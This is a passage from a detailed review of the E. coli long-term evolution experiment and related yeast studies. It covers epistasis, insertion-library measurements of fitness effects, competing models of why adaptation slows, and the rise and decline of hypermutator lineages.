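In *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019) then used founders with more varied defects. Each of 37 yeast strains lacked a different gene, and 20 populations from each strain (740 in total) evolved for 500 generations. Starting fitness explained 46% of the variation in how much the populations improved. The type of process the missing gene belonged to explained another 26%, and the particular gene another 16%. Chance and measurement error accounted for the rest.

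Two strains in the experiment began about 14% less fit than normal yeast but improved by different amounts, depending on which gene they lacked. The strain without *lat1*, a gene involved in metabolism, gained 9.2% in fitness on average, while the strain without *elp4*, which encodes part of a protein complex called Elongator, gained only 2.7%.

Rojas Echenique and colleagues also restored the missing gene in 98 of the evolved populations. Most of the new mutations still helped, though often less than they had without the gene. The size of this difference usually had little to do with how much the original deletion had reduced fitness. Some of the mutations had probably compensated for a specific defect rather than helping more because the cell was unfit.

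Starting fitness predicts the speed of adaptation less well across distant relatives. *Epistasis and evolution* describes an experiment with four *E. coli* strains, two of which shared only 57% of their genes. Among mutants of the same strain, the less fit ones adapted faster, but this did not hold between strains. In a different set of *E. coli* strains, the less fit strains did adapt faster.

The same review describes an experiment by Wünsche and colleagues that links the pattern to the LTEE's slowdown. They mixed versions of a strain that differed only in a harmless marker, and estimated the benefit of a new mutation from how quickly the marker it arose alongside spread. The average benefit fell sharply as the LTEE populations became fitter. The slowdown came mainly from this fall rather than from beneficial mutations becoming rarer.

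### A hundred thousand insertions

Reconstructed strains cover only a few mutations. The distribution of fitness effects gives a wider view by describing what proportions of possible new mutations help, harm or do nothing, and how large the effects are. Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured this distribution for the LTEE ancestors and their descendants at 2,000, 15,000 and 50,000 generations in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024).

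Couce and colleagues used a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a chromosome and usually disables any gene it lands in. For each strain, they made a library, a mixed population of cells with insertions in different places. Each library had more than 100,000 different insertions and covered over 78% of the genes. They grew the libraries in the LTEE's medium for several days and used DNA sequencing to track how common each mutant was. They compared each mutant with others of the same strain whose insertions had no effect on fitness, which stood in for the unmutated parent.

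Ten of the twelve populations gave usable results at 50,000 generations. Insertions with an advantage above 3%, the smallest that could be reliably detected, made up 0.9% of the total in the ancestors and 0.5% in the evolved strains. So after fitness gains of about 70%, the bacteria still had more than half as many of these improvements available as their ancestors did. This is hard to reconcile with Lenski and Travisano's idea that the bacteria had nearly run out of ways to improve, although insertions are not the mutations that most often spread late in the experiment.

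The decline began early. In a separate experiment with finer resolution, Couce and colleagues divided each gene into five segments and studied the population Ara+2. The share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% at 2,000 generations and 3.2% at 15,000. The methods differed, so these shares can't be compared with the 0.9% and 0.5% from the other experiment, but both experiments show a decline. A second population, Ara−1, gave similar results.

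Large benefits also became rarer relative to small ones. The benefits of mutations followed an exponential distribution in the evolved Ara+2 strains but not in the ancestor. In such a distribution, the number of mutations falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in benefit. Some theories predict this distribution for organisms that are already well adapted to their surroundings.

Evolution changed which insertions were beneficial much more than how many were. Of the insertions that were beneficial in the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at 2,000 generations, while about 77% had no clear effect and 17% had become harmful. More than 90% of the insertions that helped at 2,000 generations had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Out of every 1,000 insertions, about 68 helped the ancestor and 43 helped its descendant, but only about 4 helped both. Couce and colleagues attribute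 much of this turnover to redundancy, since disabling a process that is already disabled gains nothing. They think the steady supply of new beneficial mutations helps explain why fitness has kept rising.

Even so, the ancestor's library predicted most of the sites where mutations became dominant early on, and its predictions were better than chance for about 15,000 generations. How often mutations at a site appeared in the LTEE correlated more strongly with the length of DNA in which they could occur (0.71) than with the benefit measured in the ancestor (0.26). A moderately useful mutation that can arise in many ways often spreads before a better but rarer one appears.

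The method's main weakness is that insertions mostly disrupt genes. Mutations that appear to inactivate genes made up more than half of the early adaptive changes in the LTEE, but only about a quarter over the long run. The libraries therefore represent the early phase well but mostly miss the fine adjustments that become more important later, as well as rare new functions such as feeding on citrate. The drop from 0.9% to 0.5% shows how the supply of beneficial gene disruptions changed, but the supply of other beneficial mutations may have changed differently.

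### Whether mistakes become more costly

As the bacteria improved, harmful mutations did not become more common. In Ara+2 they made up 20.5% of insertions in the ancestor, 21.0% at 2,000 generations and 19.6% at 15,000. At 50,000 generations, two populations had a higher average insertion effect than the ancestor and three had a lower one, with no overall trend.

Couce and colleagues identified 557 genes that were essential to the ancestor in the LTEE's medium. Of these, 97 became dispensable in at least one population, while 77 previously nonessential genes became essential in at least one. Most of the newly dispensable genes were in a single population, which had spare copies of them because it had duplicated a large stretch of its DNA. In the other populations, more genes became essential than dispensable.

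A 2019 yeast experiment gave a different result. Johnson and colleagues put 91 insertions into the offspring of two distantly related strains, and the harmful ones tended to reduce fitness more in fitter offspring. But mating had made these offspring differ at tens of thousands of places in their DNA. Lineages in an evolution experiment differ by far fewer mutations, which selection has favoured one after another.

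Johnson and Desai (2022) therefore repeated the test in *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, using yeast that had evolved for 8,000 to 10,000 generations. They put the same 91 insertions into 144 clones from two environments. In a rich medium at 30°C, the average effect became more harmful as the yeast adapted, though less steeply than in the crossed strains. In a different medium at 37°C, the average effect did not change consistently. Even in the rich medium, a clone's fitness explained on average only 18% of the variation in a given insertion's effect. A model that let the effect shift at particular moments in particular populations, as would happen if a newly fixed mutation altered it, explained 54%.

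## Models of why adaptation slows

Reconstructed strains show that most beneficial mutations help less in fitter bacteria, but not whether this effect is strong enough to account for the fitness curve. Testing that requires a model that uses assumptions about single mutations to predict how a whole population's fitness will change. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski published one in 2013 together with their power law. Other models with quite different assumptions give almost the same curve over 50,000 generations but diverge later.

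### From shrinking benefits to a power law

Wiser and colleagues assumed that beneficial mutations arise at a constant rate and that their benefits follow an exponential distribution. When a mutation with benefit *s* reaches fixation, fitness rises by the factor 1 + *s*. The mean benefit of the mutations still to come shrinks by the factor

1 / (1 + *gs*)

The number *g* measures the strength of diminishing returns. If *g* is 0, benefits never shrink. With *g* = 6.0, in the range the LTEE data imply, a first mutation with a benefit of 0.1 cuts the mean benefit of later mutations to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of its original value. A second mutation with a benefit of 0.06 then cuts it to about 46% of the original.

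When *s* is small, each fixation raises the logarithm of fitness by about *s* and lowers the logarithm of the mean benefit by about *gs*. The mean benefit *m* therefore depends only on current fitness *w* and on the ancestor's mean benefit *m*₀:

*m* = *m*₀ / *w*^*g*

This approximation is rough for a step as large as 0.1, where it gives 56% instead of 63%, but most later steps are much smaller.

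The pace of adaptation depends on the mean benefit twice over. A mutation with half the benefit adds half as much fitness if it takes over. It is also about half as likely to take over, because chance more often eliminates it while it is rare. Halving the benefits therefore cuts the pace to a quarter. If *k* is the initial pace, the proportional gain in fitness per generation is

(1/*w*) d*w*/d*t* = *k* / *w*^(2*g*)

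and the solution, starting from a fitness of 1, is

*w* = (1 + 2*gkt*)^(1/(2*g*))

This is the power law that Wiser and colleagues fitted to the LTEE, with *a* = 1/(2*g*) and *b* = 2*gk*. The fitted *a* of 0.0950 corresponds to a *g* of about 5.3. At that value, once bacteria reach a fitness of 1.5, the mean benefit of a beneficial mutation is about 12% of what it was in the ancestor, and the bacteria adapt at about 1.4% of the initial pace.

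The curve has no ceiling because the model assumes that the mean benefit of beneficial mutations never reaches zero and that their supply never falls. The model shows that endless improvement is consistent with strong diminishing returns, but it is not independent evidence that the bacteria have no limit.

Nothing in the derivation is specific to bacteria. In a doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) reported the same power-law pattern in Avida, software in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete.

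### What changes the pace but not the shape

Population size and mutation rate affect *k* but not *g*. Doubling the supply of beneficial mutations at most doubles *k*, which would halve the time the population takes to reach each level of fitness. Late in the experiment, this makes little difference to fitness. After 50,000 generations, a population adapting twice as fast would have a fitness of 1.81 instead of 1.70, a level the others will reach after 100,000 generations.

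Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018) reworked the model in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* and showed why clonal interference does not change the curve's shape, even though it eliminates so many beneficial mutations. As benefits shrink, fewer new mutations survive the early risk of loss by chance, but each survivor takes longer to spread. These two changes almost cancel, so clonal interference eliminates a roughly constant share of the survivors (about three-quarters in one version of the model) and slows adaptation by about the same factor throughout.

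Baake and colleagues derived the same power law for any distribution of benefits with a finite variance, so the exponent does not depend on the exponential distribution either. The simulations in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* partly support this. More clonal interference changed the form of the curve when mutations did not interact, but not when epistasis was strong.

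In real populations, *k* may change over time. An unpublished study listed on the experiment's website, The LTEE, compared two populations and found that chance fluctuations became stronger in Ara−2 than in Ara+2 after about 2,000 generations. As a result, a given beneficial mutation is roughly twice as likely to establish itself in Ara+2.

Part of the slowdown comes from the design of the experiment. Suppose a strain doubles once an hour, so it needs 6.64 hours to grow a hundredfold and use up the glucose. A mutation that adds a tenth of a doubling per hour gives its carrier an extra 0.66 doublings a day. In a strain that already doubles twice an hour, the glucose lasts only 3.32 hours, and the same mutation adds only 0.33 doublings. Baake and colleagues call this the runtime effect. On its own, it would make *g* equal to 1, and fitness would rise roughly as the square root of time. The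 LTEE curve flattens much more sharply than that, so within this model most of the slowdown must come from epistasis.

### Running out of useful mutations

Adaptation could also slow without epistasis. If a genome has a limited stock of useful mutations and each works only once, the stock runs down, and the most helpful mutations tend to be used first. Suppose some mutations raise fitness by 10% and others by 1%, and a mutation's chance of taking over is proportional to its benefit. By the time the population has used half of the 10% mutations, it has used only about 7% of the 1% mutations.

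Benjamin Good and Michael Desai worked out the resulting fitness curve in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*. If the benefits available to the ancestor follow an exponential distribution, adaptation slows much more abruptly than it did in the LTEE. But a starting distribution with a larger share of small benefits can reproduce the observed curve. Fitness then has a ceiling, the sum of all the available benefits, which may be too high to have visibly affected the first 50,000 generations.

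Wünsche and colleagues found that the average benefit fell during the LTEE. This does not rule out a depleted stock of beneficial mutations, because using up the largest benefits first also lowers the average of the rest. Couce and colleagues' insertion libraries are harder to explain this way. Depletion can explain why some mutations stop helping, if all the ways of disabling one process count as a single item in the stock. It can't explain why most of the insertions that helped at 2,000 generations had not helped the ancestor.

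### Approaching an optimum

Fisher's geometric model, which the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930, represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction.

Suppose log fitness is minus half the squared distance from the optimum. A mutation that moves the organism one unit straight towards the optimum raises log fitness by 9.5 from a distance of 10, but by only 1.5 from a distance of 2. From a distance of 0.5, the organism overshoots, ends up equally far away on the other side and gains nothing.

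As a population gets closer to the optimum, a mutation of a given size must also point more directly toward it to be beneficial. With 50 traits, about 36% of one-unit mutations are beneficial at a distance of 10 units, about 4% at a distance of 2, and none at 0.5 or less. Late progress therefore depends on small mutations, and fitness approaches a fixed maximum.

A simpler model assumes a maximum fitness and makes every mutation's benefit shrink in proportion to the fitness still to be gained. At 80% of the way to the maximum, each mutation gives a fifth of its original benefit. This rule produces the hyperbola, which fits the LTEE poorly. Good and Desai showed that this is the only rule in which all benefits shrink by the same factor and a set of mutations gives the same final fitness in any order. The rule that Wiser and colleagues used can therefore describe the distribution of benefits,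 but it can't apply to every mutation individually. This is consistent with the reconstructed strains, in which most mutations helped less as fitness rose but *pykF* helped more.

Fisher's model assumes that fitness varies smoothly with the underlying traits and that the traits contribute to it additively. *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* reports a case that contradicts both assumptions.

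### Many small interactions

Diminishing returns can also arise without an optimum. In *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, Reddy and Desai (2021) showed that many small, unrelated interactions between genes can produce global epistasis, the tendency of a mutation's effect to depend on its carrier's overall fitness.

In a simplified version of their argument, a genome has 100 interactions, and its fitness is the number of helpful ones minus the number of harmful ones. A mutation that touches ten of them reverses each one, turning helpful into harmful and the other way round. If the genome has 50 of each kind, the mutation reverses five of each on average, and fitness does not change. Now suppose selection has produced a genome with 70 helpful interactions and 30 harmful ones. The same mutation reverses seven helpful and three harmful interactions on average,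 which lowers fitness by 8. In general, the average effect is

*s* = −2*v*(*y* − *ȳ*)

where *v* is the share of interactions that the mutation touches, *y* is the carrier's fitness and *ȳ* is the average fitness of all possible genotypes. Some mutations still help, either through a direct effect of their own or because they happen to reverse mostly harmful interactions. But they have to overcome a penalty that grows with fitness, and the same penalty makes harmful mutations more harmful.

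Lyons, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Idiosyncratic epistasis creates universals in mutational effects and evolutionary trajectories*, proposed a similar explanation. They set out to explain why fitness losses also tend to slow as organisms accumulate random mutations. The formula accounts for both patterns, since the penalty shrinks as fitness falls. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* describes this as regression to the mean. An unusually fit genotype is fit partly because of a lucky combination of genes, which almost any change is likely to spoil.

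The model also predicts that the more steeply a mutation's effect declines with fitness, the more the effect should vary among strains of equal fitness. Reddy and Desai tested this against Johnson and colleagues' 2019 data on 91 yeast insertions, and the predicted relationship explained 42% of the differences in scatter. The trend does not require a very large number of interactions. *Epistasis and evolution* describes an experiment in which researchers built 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yeast mutations, and some five to ten interactions were enough to produce the trend.

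But many mutations do not behave this way. In *Interactions between epistasis and pleiotropy in generic models of complex traits*, Brooks, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured a large set of yeast mutations in many genetic backgrounds and several environments. Only some of the mutations met the conditions under which the theory makes its predictions.

Evidence on harmful mutations is also mixed. If widespread interactions dominate, the average mutation should become more harmful as fitness rises, whereas in the version of Fisher's model above, the average effect of a random step is the same at every distance from the optimum. The LTEE libraries showed no overall trend. In evolved yeast, the average mutation became more harmful in one environment but not consistently in the other.

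### Counting mutations as well as fitness

Good and Desai compared several models with data from the six LTEE populations that had complete records and had not become hypermutators. They simulated evolution with clonal interference under each model, using many settings, and kept those that reproduced the average fitness curve. Both the limited stock and Wiser and colleagues' model could reproduce it. An "uncorrelated landscape", in which every genotype's fitness is random and unrelated to that of its neighbours, can also produce the same curve.

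Good and Desai then compared the models with the number of mutations in sequenced genomes. By 40,000 generations, a typical genome had about 60 mutations. They estimated that fewer than 30 of these were neutral, so more than half were probably beneficial. About half of the mutations accumulated after the first 10,000 generations, when fitness was already rising slowly.

These counts ruled out the uncorrelated landscape model. When fitted to the fitness curve, its simplest form predicts only six or seven beneficial mutations by 40,000 generations, because improvements almost stop appearing once fitness is high. The counts also ruled out the simple version of the limited stock model. With a starting distribution chosen to fit the fitness curve, it predicts that beneficial mutations accumulate at a nearly constant rate from the beginning, but the observed rate fell after about 10,000 generations.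 A more elaborate version, in which some improvements can arise in many more ways than others, can fit both the fitness curve and the mutation counts, but only with extra parameters.

Wiser and colleagues' model predicts that the number of beneficial mutations grows roughly as the square root of time. This was closer to the observed counts, but the best-fitting settings were unrealistic because they required more than a quarter of all single-letter DNA changes to have benefits above 1%. When Good and Desai capped benefits at four times the average, the settings became plausible, but the model still predicted slightly too few mutations early on and too many later.

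Baake and colleagues also had difficulty matching the data. Their simulations produced 19 or 27 fixed beneficial mutations in 50,000 generations, depending on the distribution of benefits, while genome studies had found 60 to 110 fixed mutations of all kinds. With exponentially distributed benefits, their simulations matched the fitness curve only if the first successful mutation had a benefit of at least about 0.14, compared with a measured value of about 0.1.

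Good and Desai therefore asked whether diminishing returns were needed to explain the later data. They left the first 10,000 generations unexplained and fitted straight lines to the remaining 40,000, assuming the distribution of fitness effects had stopped changing. Fitness rose by about 0.2% per 1,000 generations, measured as a selection coefficient, and genomes gained about 1.1 mutations per 1,000 generations. This "two-epoch" model fitted the later fitness data only slightly worse than the diminishing-returns model. When they left out the first 15,000 generations instead, the two models fitted equally well.

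On this account, an early period of diminishing returns is followed by steady improvement through mutations that each raise fitness by only about 0.2%. Their effects are too small for most competition assays to detect, but several such mutations would be spreading at once. One could remain at an intermediate frequency for thousands of generations, which in a shorter experiment would look like stable coexistence.

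Mutations can interact even if the distribution of fitness effects stays the same. Good and Desai distinguish epistasis between particular mutations from change in the whole distribution. Each fixation could change which mutations are beneficial without changing how many there are or how large their benefits are. The turnover of beneficial mutations in Couce and colleagues' libraries came close to this pattern.

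Good and Desai considered the two-epoch account consistent with the data but not strongly supported, because they had few sequenced genomes and noisy fitness measurements. A later measurement favours it somewhat. Nine populations gained 5.1% in relative fitness between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. Good and Desai's straight line, converted to relative fitness, implies a gain of about 5.5%, while the original power law implies 3.9%. The comparison is loose because some of the nine populations were hypermutators.

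Improvement can't continue at this rate forever. Extending the line to a million generations gives a fitness of about 23, which would mean a doubling time of under five minutes, shorter than that of any known bacterium. The distribution must therefore change again at some point, but the account does not predict when.

### A plateau where gains and losses balance

The models described so far leave out harmful mutations. Selection removes most of them, but in a finite population some reach fixation anyway, by chance or alongside a beneficial mutation, and they can halt improvement well before the population reaches the best possible genotype.

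In a simple model, a genome has 1,000 sites, each either good or bad, and mutations switch single sites between the two states. A beneficial mutation is 99 times as likely to take over the population as a harmful one. With 900 good sites, harmful mutations are only nine times as common as beneficial ones, so fitness rises. It stops rising at 990 good sites, where harmful mutations are 99 times as common and both kinds therefore take over at the same rate. Mutations keep accumulating after that, but fitness stays level on average. A population that began with 999 good sites would decline to the same plateau.

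Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic mutation-selection balance as an evolutionary attractor*, analysed this kind of balance in asexual populations. Without beneficial mutations, these populations would deteriorate as they lost their least-mutated members by chance. A steady supply of beneficial mutations can offset this decline. *Keeping the Red Queen in Check* argues that even rare ones are enough, and that improving and deteriorating populations should approach the same equilibrium.

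This plateau is lower in smaller populations, where chance has more effect and harmful mutations take over more easily. If a well-adapted population becomes small enough, its fitness declines. The LTEE populations seem to be far from this plateau. According to Good and Desai, even the small benefits of mutations in later generations are so large relative to the effects of chance that harmful mutations should barely slow adaptation.

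### Telling the models apart

| Model | Fitness in the far future | Mutations reaching fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | Rises without limit, ever more slowly | Beneficial ones grow as the square root of time |
| Limited stock, no epistasis | Levels off once the stock is used up | Beneficial ones eventually stop |
| Fisher's model with a fixed optimum | Levels off near the optimum | Beneficial ones become rarer and smaller |
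| Many small interactions (Reddy and Desai) | Rises as a power law until the finite set of genotypes imposes a limit | Beneficial ones grow as time to the power 2/5 |
| Two epochs (Good and Desai) | Rises steadily for as long as the distribution stays the same | About 1.1 of all kinds per 1,000 generations |
| Balance of gains and losses | Stays level on average | Beneficial and harmful ones continue and cancel out |

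Measuring fitness at 100,000 generations would distinguish some of these models. Extending Good and Desai's line from a fitness of 1.70 at 50,000 generations gives about 1.95, compared with 1.81 for the power law and 1.67 for the hyperbola. A model with a distant ceiling could still match either 1.95 or 1.81.

The number of beneficial mutations is a better guide to why adaptation slows. Between 50,000 and 100,000 generations, it should grow by about 41% under Wiser and colleagues' model and by about 32% under Reddy and Desai's. The two-epoch account implies about 55 more mutations per genome, but researchers would have to subtract the neutral ones, which accumulate steadily regardless of changes in fitness.

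Researchers could also test the limited-stock model directly by inserting beneficial mutations that a population never used into its late descendants. Without epistasis, these mutations would help the descendants as much as they helped the ancestor, unless an equivalent change had already spread. If fitness did level off, growing the same strain at several population sizes would help show why. Larger populations would settle at a higher fitness if harmful mutations were holding fitness down, but would only reach the same level sooner if the stock of beneficial mutations had run out.

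## Genome sequencing and the rise of hypermutators

Fitness assays measure how much a population has improved, but not how many mutations were responsible. Good and Desai needed mutation counts to choose between models of the slowdown, and in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* they called for more DNA sequencing of the LTEE populations. Two large sequencing projects followed.

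*Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016) analysed 264 complete genomes, two from each population at each of 11 time points. *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) sequenced mixed samples of whole populations every 500 generations. A complete genome contains all the mutations in one cell, including some that later died out. A mixed sample misses any mutation carried by fewer than about 5% to 10% of cells, but a series of mixed samples shows when each common mutation appeared and how fast it spread.

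### Steady genetic change behind a flattening curve

Genomes change even without selection, because neutral mutations build up along a line of descent at the rate at which they arise. From 19 LTEE genomes, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions*, estimated the rate of point mutations (changes to a single DNA letter) at 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per letter per generation. The ancestor's genome has about 4.63 million letters. If every point mutation were neutral, a genome would collect this many in 50,000 generations:

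(8.9 × 10⁻¹¹) × (4.63 × 10⁶) × 50,000 ≈ 21

Genome studies have found 60 to 110 fixed mutations of all kinds over that time. In populations that kept the ancestral mutation rate, roughly 30% of mutations come from mobile pieces of DNA. That leaves about 40 to 80 point mutations and other small changes, two to four times as many as neutral point mutation could account for.

Tenaillon and colleagues also compared the LTEE genomes with those of bacteria grown through repeated severe bottlenecks, which greatly weaken selection. Mutations that alter proteins, mutations between genes, and small insertions and deletions were all more common in the LTEE, as expected if selection had favoured many of them. They concluded that most fixed mutations were beneficial in populations with the ancestral mutation rate. The beneficial share fell as fitness rose, while neutral mutations kept accumulating at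 a constant rate.

Beneficial mutations can keep arriving steadily while fitness gains shrink, if each one contributes less. Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment*, found that one population's genome changed at a nearly constant rate for 20,000 generations although its adaptation slowed sharply. Several lines of evidence indicated that almost all of the mutations were beneficial, even though such a steady rate usually suggests neutral change. Under the power law, the logarithm of fitness rises by 0.376 in the first 10,000 generations and by 0.065 in the next 10,000. If both periods had the same number of mutations, the average later mutation would contribute about a sixth as much as the average earlier one.

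The mixed samples show selection more directly. By chance alone, a mutation would take millions of generations to spread through a population this size, so one that spreads within a few thousand must be beneficial or share a genome with a beneficial mutation. Good and colleagues found signs of rapid adaptation throughout the 60,000 generations, with several beneficial variants competing at once in each population. In most populations, distinct lineages also coexisted for long periods and kept evolving separately.

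These results fit continued adaptation better than a plateau, but they don't settle which model of the slowdown is right. Wiser and colleagues' model predicts a falling share of beneficial mutations. Under Good and Desai's two-epoch account, the share can also fall at first, but among new mutations it should then stay constant.

The genes in which selection favoured mutations also changed over time. In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) looked at *topA*, *fis* and *dusB*, three genes that affect how DNA coils. Ten of the twelve populations acquired mutations in these genes within the first 10,000 generations. Ara+3 never had a detectable mutation in any of them, apart from ones that leave the protein unchanged, even though its mutation rate rose greatly. Yet a *topA* mutation from another population makes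 the ancestor 14.6% fitter. Maddamsetti and Grant suggest that such mutations can succeed only early on, before other changes alter their effect.

In *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series* (2022), the same two researchers applied a new statistical test to 62,750 generations of data. They found strong evidence of continuing selection for mutations in important regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes. Libraries of gene disruptions mostly miss beneficial adjustments like these.

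### Broken repair genes

The mutation rate rose greatly in six of the twelve populations. Cells normally remove most copying errors and chemical damage from their DNA, and a mutation that disables one of the genes responsible raises the error rate across the genome. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* reports that the point mutation rate typically rose about a hundredfold.

Four of the six populations lost the function of *mutS* or *mutL*, which cells need for mismatch repair, the correction of wrongly paired letters after copying. In the other two, the main defect was in *mutT*, whose enzyme destroys a damaged building block of DNA before the cell can use it. Researchers can tell from sequencing which system failed because each defect produces a different mix of mutations. Cells without working *mutT* mostly turn A–T letter pairs into C–G pairs, while cells without mismatch repair mostly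 turn A–T pairs into G–C pairs or the reverse.

Sniegowski and colleagues reported the first LTEE hypermutators in 1997. Lecture slides by Sniegowski (2017) date three of them to 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations. Maddamsetti and Grant used Good and colleagues' data to find when the responsible mutations first appeared in all six populations:

| Population | Main repair gene affected | First appearance (generations) | Later fall in the mutation rate |
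|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | 2,250 | To near the ancestral rate |
| Ara+3 | *mutS* | 2,750 | Yes |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | 4,750 | Yes |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | 7,250 | None reported |
| Ara−1 | *mutT* | 26,250 | By about half |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | 34,750 | None reported |

For a time, Ara+6 contained a minority lineage that was even more error-prone. It had acquired a *mutS* defect by 1,250 generations, through the same one-letter insertion that later appeared in Ara+3. The lineage never took over and died out by 20,000 generations.

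### How a hypermutator takes over

A broken repair gene spreads by hitchhiking. It does not help a cell grow, but it shares a genome with a beneficial mutation and becomes more common as that mutation spreads. The two stay together because the bacteria do not exchange genes.

Hypermutators begin at a disadvantage because more mutations are harmful than beneficial, but the disadvantage is small. An ancestral cell has only about 0.0005 new point mutations per generation, so even a hundredfold increase leaves about 95% of offspring without one. Estimates from the LTEE put the resulting loss of fitness at about 1%.

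Between one in a million and one in 100,000 cells lose a repair gene each generation. Selection removes about 1% of the resulting hypermutators per generation. Gains and losses balance when hypermutators make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the population, which is the first rate divided by the second. At 0.05%, a flask with 5 million cells would contain about 2,500 hypermutators.

Each of these cells is about 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over. Together they have about a 5% chance of producing it:

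0.0005 × 100 = 0.05

If a normal cell produces the winner, hypermutators remain rare and the next race starts from similar odds. Over 14 such races, the chance that a hypermutator wins at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. One win is usually enough for hypermutators to take over, because a hypermutator lineage that reaches 1% of the population has an even chance of producing the next winner, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour.

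This calculation explains how hypermutators can spread, but it is too simple to predict how many populations they will take over. Good and Desai estimated that a typical genome had gained more than 30 beneficial mutations by 40,000 generations. With a 5% chance of a takeover for each mutation, only about a fifth of populations should have remained free of hypermutator takeovers, but half did. Some beneficial mutations may have spread together, which would mean fewer races. A hypermutator's odds probably also worsen as adaptation slows, because a mutation with a benefit of less than 1% can't offset its fitness disadvantage.

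### A hundredfold supply and a small lead

Hypermutators adapted faster. In the fitness data that Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski published in 2013, populations that became hypermutators early had higher average fitness at 28 of 31 time points than those with the ancestral mutation rate. The three fittest of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested later were also hypermutators.

The hypermutators' lead in fitness was modest. Fitness across the nine populations, three of them hypermutators, had a standard deviation of about 5%. An average gap of 10% between the hypermutators and the other six would account for all of that variation, so the true gap can't have been much larger. This comparison leaves out three more hypermutators, Ara−2, Ara−3 and Ara+6, whose fitness researchers could not measure reliably in later generations.

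The power law partly explains why a hundredfold supply of mutations gave the hypermutators only a small lead. The initial pace *k* and the number of generations *t* appear in its formula only as a product, so a faster pace shortens the time scale but leaves the exponent unchanged. With the fitted values, a population that adapted 100 times as fast would have a fitness of 2.62 after 50,000 generations, which an ordinary population would reach after 5 million.

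That would be a lead of about 55%, still far more than the populations achieved. Late in the experiment, multiplying the pace by *M* multiplies fitness by about *M*^0.095, so a 10% lead implies a pace only about 2.7 times as fast. Most of the extra mutations evidently did not speed up adaptation.

Clonal interference is one reason that adaptation does not speed up in proportion to the supply of mutations, because it eliminates a larger share of beneficial mutations when they are more common. De Visser, Zeyl and colleagues (1999), in *Diminishing returns from mutation supply rate in asexual populations*, tested this with *E. coli* populations that differed in mutation supply. The pace of adaptation was proportional to the supply only when populations were small or initially well adapted. They also found a "speed limit" on adaptation that more mutations could not raise.

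The supply of mutations matters more in other settings. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* describes an experiment in which 12 *E. coli* strains, each missing one or more repair genes, evolved in the presence of five antibiotics. Resistance increased at a speed roughly proportional to the mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate, which adapted much more slowly. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* reports that high rates also limit adaptation in bacteria evolving without antibiotics. Raising the mutation rate can therefore bring smaller and smaller benefits and eventually slow adaptation.

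### The accumulated damage

When a beneficial mutation spreads through a hypermutator population, many other mutations spread with it. In 2003, Lenski, Winkworth and Riley sequenced parts of 36 genes and extrapolated to the whole genome. They predicted that over 20,000 generations a hypermutator population would accumulate about 250 mutations that left proteins unchanged, compared with about 3 in a normal one. In Ara−3, more than 100 mutations reached fixation in a single takeover at about 45,000 generations. Most mutations in these populations are nearly neutral, so counting them is a poor way to measure adaptation.

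Passenger mutations that are harmless in the flask may be harmful elsewhere. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs*, grew bacteria from generation 50,000 on foods other than glucose. Strains with higher mutation rates had lost significantly more of their ability to grow on these foods. They grew better at lower temperatures, which suggests that many mutations had made their enzymes less stable. Cooper and Lenski had earlier found no significant difference between hypermutators and other populations after 20,000 generations. They attributed most losses to mutations that improved growth on glucose but harmed it on other foods. The results may differ partly because Leiby and Marx tested later generations and measured growth directly.

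### Lowering the mutation rate again

As beneficial mutations become less valuable, the 1% loss of fitness from a high mutation rate matters more. A mutation that lowers the rate can then spread because it reduces the number of damaged offspring.

In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (2013), Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues traced such a change in Ara−1. The *mutT* defect had raised its point-mutation rate about 150-fold. Two lineages then independently acquired mutations in *mutY*, another repair gene, which cut the rate by about 40% to 60%. Without *mutT*, cells often insert a damaged G opposite an A. The *mutY* enzyme then removes the A, which is the correct letter, and the repair makes the error permanent. Breaking *mutY* therefore prevents some of these mutations.

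Halving the mutation rate reduced the fitness loss due to harmful mutations from about 1% to about 0.5%. A full return to the ancestral rate would eliminate nearly all of the remaining 0.5%, but the population would lose a roughly 50-fold advantage in producing new beneficial mutations. The LTEE therefore suggests that mutation rates are more likely to fall in stages while a population is still adapting.

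Ara−2 lowered its mutation rate much further because its unusual defect was easy to undo. Its *mutL* gene normally contains three copies of a six-letter sequence, but the hypermutators had four, and cells often gain or lose copies of such repeats by accident. A version with working repair reached fixation at about 42,250 generations and returned the mutation rate to near its original level.

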